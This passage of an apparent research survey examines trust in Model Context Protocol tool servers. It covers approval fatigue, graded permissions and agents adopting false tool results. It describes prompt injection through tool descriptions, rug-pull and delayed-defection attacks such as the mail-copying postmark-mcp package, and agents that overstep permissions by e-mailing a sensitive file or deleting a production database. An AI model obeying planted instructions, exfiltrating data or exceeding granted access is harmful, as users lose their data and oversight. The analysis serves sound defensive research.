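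*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that hosts do not themselves verify which tool the model selects or which arguments it writes. In one of its examples, two connected servers both offered a tool called send_email. Unless the prompt names the server, the user cannot tell when the model has picked the wrong one.

Servers can also send questions to the user. Under the July revision, a server can respond to a call by requesting more information, and the host then repeats the call with the user's reply. The Model Context Protocol's example is a request for a GitHub username. The server writes the question, so users need to be able to tell it apart from the host's prompts.

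### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much a user's permission excuses. The dispute concerned the command configured to start a local tool server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX found that Anthropic's original MCP code would run any command it received in this way, even if no tool server started. The researchers first noticed this in a program called GPT Researcher, which accepted the command from its user. They say they ran commands on six live services belonging to real companies, and they estimate that 200,000 servers are at risk.

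Anthropic replied that this was not "a valid security vulnerability" because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. LangChain, whose software connects GPT Researcher to MCP, also said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with such connections and state that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX answered that most developers are not security engineers and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix a weakness in official code.

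Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a program on the user's own computer. Starting a local server means running a command, and the user consents by reading and approving it. On a web service, however, the person who enters the command may be the attacker, and the company that bears the loss may never see a prompt. Even on the user's own computer, the reply holds only if the host asks for approval again when a command changes, which Cursor did not do until July 2025.

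### How well people choose servers

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested whether people can spot a malicious server before they install it. Twenty participants, most of them students, researchers or developers, used a mock marketplace where four of the 13 servers were malicious. They first chose servers for a travel-planning agent without being warned about malicious ones. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants (75%) picked at least one malicious server. Someone picking three servers at random would have a 71% chance of including a malicious one, so the participants showed no sign of doing better than chance.

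The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. The six participants with security roles found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for everyone else, but one of the six found none.

In the last task, the researchers named the malicious servers and asked participants how each attack worked. Only one participant correctly explained the rug pull, in which a server changes after the user has approved it. Some common launch commands download a fresh copy of the server each time it starts, so a malicious update can take effect without the user installing anything.

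The sample was small, and participants knew the servers were not for real use, so they may have taken less care than usual. But real marketplaces can also mislead careful users. The same researchers submitted a server whose documentation stated that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three marketplaces they tried accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use".

### How well people review calls

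A user chooses a server once but may have to approve hundreds of its calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may simply prefer a different plan.

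Anthropic also measured attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. It did not tell them what it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

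Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the figures to explain why the classifier would replace prompts as the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, whereas the case for approval is about users who have something to lose. On the other hand, users can see less of what a call to a third-party tool will do than they can with a dangerous command, so they might catch even fewer harmful calls.

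Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users still supervised the agent, but approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often. Interrupting can rescue a long coding task, but it can't undo an e-mail that the agent has already sent.

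In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

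### Consent erosion and graded permissions

Li and colleagues argue that approval prompts contribute to "consent erosion", the gradual growth of an agent's permissions beyond what the user meant to allow. This happens as users choose "always allow" or click "allow once" without reading. Most hosts ask for approval of a tool as a whole, so permission to search one folder is also permission to search every other folder the tool can reach.

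In their main example, an agent needs to find prices in a sales folder to answer a customer's question. The user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for file search. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the whole home folder, compresses a sensitive file it finds there and e-mails it to an outsider. The host doesn't prompt the user about any of this, because the user has already approved the tools.

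The ConLeash system summarises each call by four properties: where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. It orders the values of each property from narrower to broader. A user's approval of a call with summary φ′ covers a new call with summary φ, written φ ⊑ φ′, only if φ is no broader than φ′ on any of the four properties. ConLeash runs covered calls without prompting the user.

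For other calls, ConLeash offers several levels of permission. A user might allow a search of the current file, its folder or the whole project, and the choice becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also set absolute limits in plain language, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients". ConLeash blocks any call it detects breaking such a limit, whatever else the user has approved.

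Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions from six developers and judged that 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's classifier detected six, and "always allow" detected none. The comparison favours ConLeash because it uses ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic designed its classifier to find dangerous actions rather than calls that cross such a boundary.

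A study of 16 people also compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts. Participants granted lasting permission within a stated boundary in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and lasting permission for a whole tool in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

Before the study, 13 participants said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. During the study, participants chose "always allow" for only 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompts, so they were probably more careful than usual. The main results cover which permissions people granted and how they felt about the system, but don't show how many harmful calls people would refuse.

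ConLeash uses a language model to summarise each call, which took 4.69 seconds per call, or 70 seconds over 15 calls. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the summaries in advance would remove most of the delay. Their threat model excludes malicious servers, which is a more serious limitation for third-party tools.

### How trust scores affect attention

A host could also use a trust score to decide when to ask, and skip the prompt for a tool with a long clean record. A good record lowers the estimate of p in the condition pqL > k, so asking becomes less worthwhile. Skipping routine prompts may also raise q, the chance that the user notices a harmful call.

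Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If its testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later because the prompts had worn down their attention, a host that filters out routine requests could keep users' catch rate near 17%. If the filter also hides a share h of the harmful calls, users catch 17% × (1 − h) of all harmful calls, which is more than 5% as long as h is below about 0.7.

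That leaves plenty of room for error if harmful calls are spread across tools regardless of the tools' scores. But a server that defects late has a clean record until then. Because of its score, the user sees almost none of its calls, so h is close to 1 for the most dangerous server. This leads to overtrust, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*.

Asking the user to approve a random sample of a trusted tool's calls helps only a little. If the host asks about one call in 20 and the user notices 17% of the harmful calls they are asked about, the user has less than a 1% chance of stopping a single theft. Random prompts may reveal repeated misconduct, but to prevent one large loss, the host has to decide when to ask based on what the call would do, regardless of the tool's record.

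### False alarms in a session

The host could also alert the user when a tool starts to behave differently, if its alerts are usually correct. SHIELD, a defence that monitors for such changes, has a false-flag rate of 7.7%. If that rate applies to each call, a session of 15 harmless calls produces about 1.2 false alarms on average (15 × 0.077). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70% (1 − 0.923¹⁵).

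If one session in 100 contained a single harmful call and the alarm always caught it, the user would still see about 115 false alarms for every real one. Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people would still be reading carefully when the real one came.

Anthropic's classifier reduces false alarms by checking flagged actions a second time. The fast first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower second check brings this down to 0.4%. At that rate, a user would get about one false alarm every 17 sessions of 15 calls each. But with the second check, the classifier also misses more of the real actions that overstep users' wishes, 17% instead of 6.6%.

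Most alarms from Claude Code's classifier also never reach the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue, and control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That works well for an agent's own mistakes. But if the host suspects the tool server, it should stop using the server while it checks, because every further call gives a hostile operator another chance to attack.

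### Events that should bring a person back

A host should ask the user for approval at a tool's first use, after a change to its definition, when it needs wider access, before an irreversible action, and after a confirmed drift alarm (a warning that the tool's behaviour has changed). It should ask on these occasions however high the tool's trust score is. Researchers have tested parts of this list separately, but the full list is design advice.

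When a tool is first used, it has no record with this user, and the user knows best whether the task needs it. The marketplace study tested people's judgement at first use and found it poor. Approval therefore shows that the user wants the tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool is safe, so the host should complete its own checks before asking for approval.

After a tool's definition changes, the old approval applies to text that the server no longer uses. Pinning reliably detects the change, but the user may not be able to judge the new version. Prompts asking for approval again could also be frequent, given how often registered servers change. Showing only the changed words would make these prompts quicker to read, but this suggestion is untested.

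Giving a tool wider access needs a new decision because its good behaviour in one folder is weak evidence of what it would do with the rest of the computer. This is the best-tested item because of ConLeash's results on recorded sessions, but those results cover agents that overstep their permissions, not hostile servers.

Irreversible actions need approval because lowering a tool's score afterwards cannot undo them. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in one request, without a confirmation prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But in its own experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. People might pay more attention to a separate screen that names the recipient or the files at risk, as they seem to with plans, but this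 too is design advice.

A drift alarm has to override the trust score because a server may have an excellent score just before it turns malicious. Tests of MCPShield and SHIELD measured the defences' errors but not how people respond to the warnings. With a false-flag rate of 7.7% per call, users would probably learn to dismiss the warnings. A better design would suspend the tool, run a second check and ask the user only if that check also finds a problem.

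## Whether agents can judge tool results themselves

If users overlook most dangerous calls, the agent may be a better judge of its tools. It reads every result in full, it doesn't tire, and it may already know roughly what the answer should be. When no program can check the outcome of a call, the agent also has to rely on its own judgement to learn from the tool's record.

### What Anthropic asks of its models

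Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the users. Tool outputs, documents and search results are not principals, so a command inside an e-mail has no authority of its own.

This covers whose instructions the model should follow, but not which information it should believe. Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, but it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. According to the constitution, rules work better when errors would do serious harm, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A hostile tool server can create all three conditions. Whether to rely on the model therefore depends on how good its judgement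 is in practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always behave as the constitution describes.

### False results in final answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the work) and a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. To make a result false, they changed only the content relevant to the answer, so false results otherwise looked like true ones.

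The search test used 418 factual questions. An agent that searched for the current German chancellor, for example, would read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In the sub-agent test, the agent requested summaries of three documents, and each summary contained one false main claim. In the code test, the agent solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number its program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

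The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reaches the agent's final answer, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. With plausible errors, the averages were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
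| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models differed most with the code executor, where adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. With search, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41.1% of the false answers. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted about half of the false answers and had an override rate between 33.3% and 40.0%. Newer models may do better.

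Agents repeated implausible errors less often, but still too often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents repeated it in 12.6% of runs. They repeated invented names and impossible numbers or dates in 36.9% of runs. When the code executor's output was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, they repeated it in 24.5%.

Longer tasks didn't reliably help agents judge tool results. When agents answered questions about a long document through a sub-agent, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They were more than 98% accurate when the tools returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% accurate when both tools returned false ones.

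These tests mostly gave the agent a fair chance to notice the error, because the models often knew the answer or could work it out. But an agent searching a user's mail can't know from its training whether the user's accountant wrote last week, so it has no knowledge that would contradict an empty search result.

### When an agent should follow the tool

A high adoption rate doesn't prove overtrust, because agents use tools to find out things they don't know. The override rate is better evidence, but a model that knows the right answer may not be sure of it. Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability m, the tool's answer is right with probability t, and their errors are independent. If the two answers differ, at most one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the tool are

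t(1 − m) : m(1 − t).

When a tool's answer conflicts with the agent's own, the tool is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than the agent. If the agent has a 55% chance of being right, about the average in the search test, and the search is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the search. An agent that expects search engines to be reliable therefore has good reason to drop its own answer. The agents in the main test had no warning that the researchers had falsified the results.

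But m varies from question to question. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit, after reading false search results. If an agent is 99% sure of its answer and the search is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the agent's answer. Switching is then a mistake, even if the agent has every reason to trust the search engine. It is also a mistake to report a number as the name of the German chancellor, however reliable the source usually is.

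### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that agents made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. In code runs where two Qwen models adopted the false number, the models mentioned a conflict in the reasoning before their final answers in 88% to 96% of cases, and the correct number in 64% to 73%.

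In the search and code runs where agents adopted false content, only 4.2% of final answers included a warning to the user. The figure was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries from its search runs but never warned the user in the corresponding answers.

The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of cases. They may have detected fewer problems, but their developer provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts. The Qwen results are more informative because Qwen provides the full reasoning text.

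An agent may express doubt and still follow the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote more and expressed more uncertainty when it received misleading evidence. More hedging after the first search was associated with failure rather than recovery. How confident or doubtful an agent sounds is therefore an unreliable signal for the host.

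### When a tool is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues also compared unreliable tools with having no evidence. They kept the agent, prompt and available actions the same, and varied whether the tool returned sound evidence, misleading evidence or none. With no evidence, the agent had to answer from memory. Most of their tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

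Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with sound evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. In a small arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator feedback and 14% with a calculator that gave wrong answers.

We can apply the rule derived earlier to these scores. It says that a tool is worth using if its probability of failure is below B/(B + L). For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, B is the 22.5 points gained from sound evidence and L is the 17.6 points lost to misleading evidence, so the tool is worth using if it misleads the agent on fewer than about 56% of questions. For GPT-4o, B is 13.1 and L is 49.9, so the limit is about 21%. The stronger model needs a more reliable tool because it gains less from sound evidence and loses more to misleading evidence.

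The HotpotQA result partly reflects the effect of irrelevant information rather than false information. In the misleading condition, the agent received real paragraphs about other subjects. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps, which suggests that it kept searching without success. Closely related but wrong pages did slightly less harm, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 9.5. The calculator test did use false values, but Zhang and colleagues call it a pilot. All the models they tested are now old.

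Qwen2.5-7B recovered when only the first search was misleading and later ones were sound, scoring 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. One bad result is therefore much less dangerous than repeated bad results, at least when the agent can search again before it acts.

### Why stronger models resist in one test and defer in another

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally adopted fewer false results. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of the false search answers, compared with 78.9% for Gemma-4-12B, and the gap was much wider with the sub-agent (22.5% against 61.4%). There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which adopted slightly more false calculations than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

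Wang and Vemuri (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *When the Tool Decides*. They asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subject areas and gave them a graph neural network that predicted each paper's subject from its citation links. An agent based on the smallest Qwen2.5 model that could use the tool, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the network 60% of the time. Agreement rose to 97% with 3 billion parameters and 98% with 7 billion.

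The findings differ partly because Yang and colleagues counted only false results, whereas Wang and Vemuri counted agreement with all results, right or wrong. A model that gets better at reading a tool's output and repeating it in the required format will agree with the tool more often, even if it gets no better at spotting errors. Nearly all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a range in which models are still learning to use tools at all.

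Another reason is that the agent was less accurate without the tool. On its own, the 7-billion-parameter model classified between 16% and 42% of papers correctly, depending on how similar each paper was to its neighbours. The network got between 30% and 71% right. It was more accurate than the model in each group of papers, so following it was the better policy unless the agent could tell which predictions were wrong. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, followed the network only 53% and 60% of the time. As a result, their accuracy was 32% and 36%, while the network's on the same papers was 49%.

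Wang and Vemuri nevertheless consider the deference harmful, because choosing the best of several methods for each paper would have raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent with the network, because it could not have used one of the methods, a lookup of the subjects of neighbouring papers. The researchers gave that lookup to a different agent.

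The stronger evidence is that the agent did not use a warning available to it. The network came with a second function that returned an anomaly score, and the instructions explained that a high score meant the prediction was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make up to six calls, but in 83% of cases it made exactly one.

Together, the two studies suggest that a model follows a tool unless it has a strong competing answer. Larger models know more facts, so they have more such answers in a factual quiz, but size helps less with specialised predictions that they can't check. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is right, stronger models will not solve the problem for tools that return private or specialised data, which are the tools an agent needs most.

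### Commands and facts

An agent may also treat the same text differently depending on where it appears. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed malicious instructions in users' messages, tool definitions and tool results, and counted how often ten open-weight models followed them. Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning their developers advertise tool use as a main goal of training.

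The agent-native models obeyed 53.3% of the instructions in a tool's description and 6.7% of those in a tool's result. The general-purpose models obeyed 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data. The description and result rates come from separate sets of 50 and 24 attack cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large, and nine of the ten models obeyed instructions in descriptions more often than instructions in results.

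Treating tool results as data rather than instructions is close to what Anthropic's constitution asks for, but a model that does this can resist hostile commands and still be easy to mislead. It may ignore a result containing the instruction "forward this invoice to the following address", but it will use a false account number, because the number is data. Training a model to disregard commands in results therefore offers little protection against false facts.

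The comparison with users' messages was more closely matched, because Syed and Yasaei used identical wording and made the same tools available. On average, general-purpose models obeyed instructions in tool definitions and results 35.8 percentage points less often than the same instructions from a user. For agent-native models the difference was 11.6 points, and model size had almost no effect. Training for tool use may have taught agent-native models to give tools more authority, but a comparison of five models with five others can't establish the cause.

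Whether a model accepts a false claim can depend on where the claim comes from. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false calculations, either as output from a code executor or in a user's message. The models adopted 40.2% of those from the executor but only 1.8% of those from the user. They adopted false search results at nearly the same rate from either source (75.4% and 77.4%). The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source may not fully explain the gap. Still, the models caught nearly all the false calculations in users' messages, so they can do the arithmetic needed to catch more of them in a tool's output.

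### Reliability labels

A host that keeps a trust score for each tool could put the score beside the tool's result and let the model decide how much to rely on the result. Yang and colleagues tested a very similar approach by adding a reliability label of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 to false search results and telling six models to take the labels into account. The average adoption rate was 73.7% with a label of 0.95, 71.8% with 0.50 and 71.5% with 0.10.

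If the label is the probability that the result is right, changing it from 0.95 to 0.10 should have reversed many decisions. For an agent whose own answer is right with probability 0.55, the odds go from 16 to 1 in favour of the tool to 11 to 1 against it. The six models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without searching. If they had kept those answers whenever the label was 0.10, they would have adopted at most about 47% of the false results. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 66.9% of the false results when the label was 0.10 and 66.8% when it was 0.95, so it made no visible use of the label.

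Verbal labels worked slightly better than numbers. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with "High", and every model adopted less with "Low". Naming the source made almost no difference, with adoption at 72.4% when the label attributed the result to Wikipedia and 71.1% when it named the social network X. This suggests that verifying a publisher's identity is also of little use if the model only reads the publisher's name.

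A Beta model score pasted into the context as text would be the same kind of label. The negotiating agents described earlier also gained little from seeing scores alone, and here even an instruction to consider the labels changed little. The host therefore has to act on the score rather than leave that to the agent.

### Prompts and training

Instructions on how to handle a suspicious result had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues tried three. One told the model to compare results with what it already knew, another to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the last to disclose conflicts to the user. These are the averages for six models:

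| Instruction | Search: false results adopted | Sub-agent: false results adopted | Code: false results adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false results most in two of the three tests, but it also led models to reject correct results. In the search test, it prevented 7.8 adoptions per 100 false results and lost 3.3 right answers per 100 correct results. Even if every prevented adoption became a right answer, the instruction would raise accuracy only if more than about 30% of the results were false. The threshold for the sub-agent is also about 30%. An agent should probably stop using a tool that is wrong that often.

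Verification did not similarly reduce accuracy, though it uses extra calls. Its benefit was probably limited because the agent could verify results only with the tool that had produced them. In the search test, repeating a query returned the same false result.

Zhang and colleagues had even less success with simple fixes. A prompt that warned the agent about unreliable feedback brought modest gains. They also built a check that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent results, which helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but harmed Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen, the check rejected nearly all misleading results at a high level of corruption, but the final answers improved only a little because the agent then had to rely on its own limited knowledge.

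Small-scale training has not solved the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on search tasks using several common methods. The most successful was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to teach a model to prefer one, in this case the one that resisted the false result. It reduced adoption of false results in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Training on examples of successful resistance raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

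Models seem to contain the information needed to spot a false tool result, even when they fail to do so. In the code test, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the first tool result, and it separated true results from false ones almost perfectly. They then altered that activity during the run to make the models more sceptical. A mild change helped Qwen3-30B reject false numbers and answer more accurately. The strongest change made all three models less accurate even when the tool was right. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, so a host that rents a model from another company cannot.

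### Giving the agent a track record

In the main test, the agents had no history with the tool, so they could judge a result by its plausibility or their own knowledge, but not by the tool's past performance. The test therefore shows how agents handle a false result from a tool they have no particular reason to doubt, but not whether they could learn to doubt it.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MCPShield's) did give models a record to learn from, though of other models rather than tools. In the main experiments, a model had to answer a question after seeing four peers' answers to it and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right, and the other three always gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

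The strongest models named the reliable peer more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could also use this knowledge to answer more accurately. On 90 general-knowledge questions in the adversarial version, Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.4% correctly when it saw only the peers' current answers and 97.8% when it also saw the history and had to name the most reliable peer.

Small models needed more help. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters by rewarding correct final answers, and the models' accuracy rose. To check whether the models were using the peers' past records, the researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the peer with the good record was now wrong. A model that trusted the record should have failed, but one Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which means it had mostly learned to judge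 the current answers. When both peers in that test were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

The remedy was to split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. This forces it to form a view of the peers before the current answers can distract it. Without any training, the split raised the same small Qwen model's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7%.

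The profiles may have succeeded where the reliability labels failed because knowing that a source is unreliable is most useful when a better source is available. Zhou and colleagues' models could switch to another peer whose answer was right. The models with labelled search results had only one answer, and their alternative was to trust their memory. The profiles may also have worked better because the model wrote them itself as a separate step, whereas the labels were one more field in a long result.

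The peers were also unusually easy to tell apart. Real tools are rarely always right or always wrong, so five calls are often too few to tell a good one from a poor one. The history did not mark which past answers were right, so the models had to work that out themselves. An agent can do this with exam questions, but not with old mail searches unless someone has checked the results.

An agent that does act on a peer's record can be misled when that peer's reliability changes. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash with the two-step method dropped by more than 40%, because the model had learned to rely on the peer with the good record, which was now wrong.

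### Rules for the host

If the model doesn't act on a low score, the host can do so before the model reads the result. It might send the request to another tool, hold back the result until a second source agrees, or stop the agent from taking an irreversible step based on that result alone.

A host could also ask the model for its own answer before the call and compare it with the tool's result in code. That would catch many cases in which a false result replaces a correct answer, but it would also raise many false alarms. In the arithmetic test, the models were wrong about 15% of the time without the tool. If 1% of the code executor's results were false, only about one disagreement in 16 would come from a false result. At the same rate for search, where the models were wrong 45% of the time, it would be about one in 46. The comparison can't be made for a private mailbox, because the model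 has no answer of its own.

The agent's behaviour can also help predict whether a run will fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on features of the agent's first tool call, such as how many words the question, query and result had in common. Given one run that later failed and one that succeeded, it picked out the failure about 80% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, where chance would be 50%. But when only the first result was misleading and later ones were sound, it did no better than chance. A host could use such a signal to trigger a second check, but not to reject a tool outright.

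Fixed rules can also reduce accuracy. Wang and Vemuri built one that replaced the network's prediction with the neighbour lookup whenever a paper's neighbours mostly shared a subject. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for papers whose neighbours really were similar, but it fell for the others, and overall accuracy dropped from 48.1% to 47.5%. They had found a gain of seven points in a first trial on one sample, but it disappeared when they repeated the test on five. Even their best method, which used four kinds of information about each paper, closed only about a third of the gap between always following the network and always choosing the best option. A host that overrules its tools therefore has to test the rule on new cases, as it would the tool.

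## Whether good past behaviour predicts future behaviour

Even if a host judged every past result correctly, its records would show only how a tool has behaved so far. Critics of trust scores object that an attacker can run an honest server until users rely on it, then start to do harm. Before that switch, called delayed defection, the attacker's record looks exactly like an honest operator's.

A common example is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send mail through the e-mail company Postmark. Developers installed it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Koi, the security company that exposed the attack in 2025, reports that 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied users' mail to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also says the package turned malicious in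 that version. Postmark says the package impersonated it and that it had no part in the attack.

### Fifteen versions in two days

Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but the fifteen honest versions of postmark-mcp spanned only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 17 September as the release date of version 1.0.16, the first malicious one. Someone who installed the package immediately and sent 20 messages a day would have had about 40 clean calls. By the rule of three, these show only that the failure rate was probably below 7.5%.

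Many users may have trusted the package more for Postmark's name than for its own record. Koi found that the developer had taken Postmark's code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. A signature check against Postmark's key would have exposed the copy from the start. But checking the developer's background would have reassured users, because Koi describes a software engineer who used his real name and had many legitimate projects.

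The number of victims is uncertain. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Koi estimates that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, based on guesses about how many downloads were in use and how much mail each user sent.

An agent could not have noticed the theft from what it received. In the code that Snyk published, the send tool's definition has no field for blind copies, and its result lists only a message number, the recipient and the subject. The definition apparently stayed the same when the malicious code was added, so a pinned definition would still have matched, but a hash of the program file would have changed. A host that scored each version separately would also have started a new score at 1.0.16, although with so many releases in three days, no version would have built up much of a record.

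### What 100 clean calls can show

Suppose 1% of servers plan to defect and the rest never do any harm. After n clean calls, the host wants to know the chance that a server belongs to the 1%. Let π be the share of servers that plan to defect, and s the probability that such a server would still be honest after n calls. By Bayes' rule, the chance is

πs / (πs + 1 − π).

The host doesn't know s, which depends on how patient attackers are. These are the results after 100 clean calls under three assumptions:

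| When a dishonest server defects | Chance it is still honest after 100 calls | Chance that a server with 100 clean calls plans to defect |
|---|---|---|
| With a 5% chance at each call | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Equally likely at any of the first 200 calls | 50% | 0.5% |
| Always after call 100 | 100% | 1% |

A clean record is therefore strong evidence against impatient attackers and no evidence at all against those who wait longer than the record.

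If the switch is equally likely at any of the first 200 calls, 100 clean calls roughly halve the probability that a server is dishonest but do not make the next call any safer. The remaining dishonest servers have fewer calls left in which to defect, so each is more likely to defect at the next one. A new server has a 1 in 20,000 chance of defecting at its first call (1% × 1/200). After 100 clean calls, the chance that it defects at the next call is 0.00005/0.995, or about 1 in 19,900. If the risk is too high for a task at the first call, it is still too high after 100 clean calls. The rule of three gives a bound that keeps falling with each clean call because it assumes that nobody chooses when the tool fails.

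An attacker can time an attack by what a call contains instead of how many calls came before it. A mail server reads every message it sends, so a malicious one can behave normally until a message contains a password or a large invoice. A record of routine messages is therefore weak evidence of how the server will treat a valuable one.

The host may also record harmful calls as clean. The calculation assumes that the host detects the first theft, but postmark-mcp reported an ordinary success each time it copied a message. If the host never detects thefts, 100 apparently clean calls leave the probability at 1%, however soon the attackers start stealing.

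### What an operator loses by defecting

Economists would reply that an operator who can choose when to defect can also choose not to. Honest service earns money, and an operator caught stealing loses that income. If each honest call earns the operator v, and the operator values each later call at δ times the one before, then future honest business is worth

v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ).

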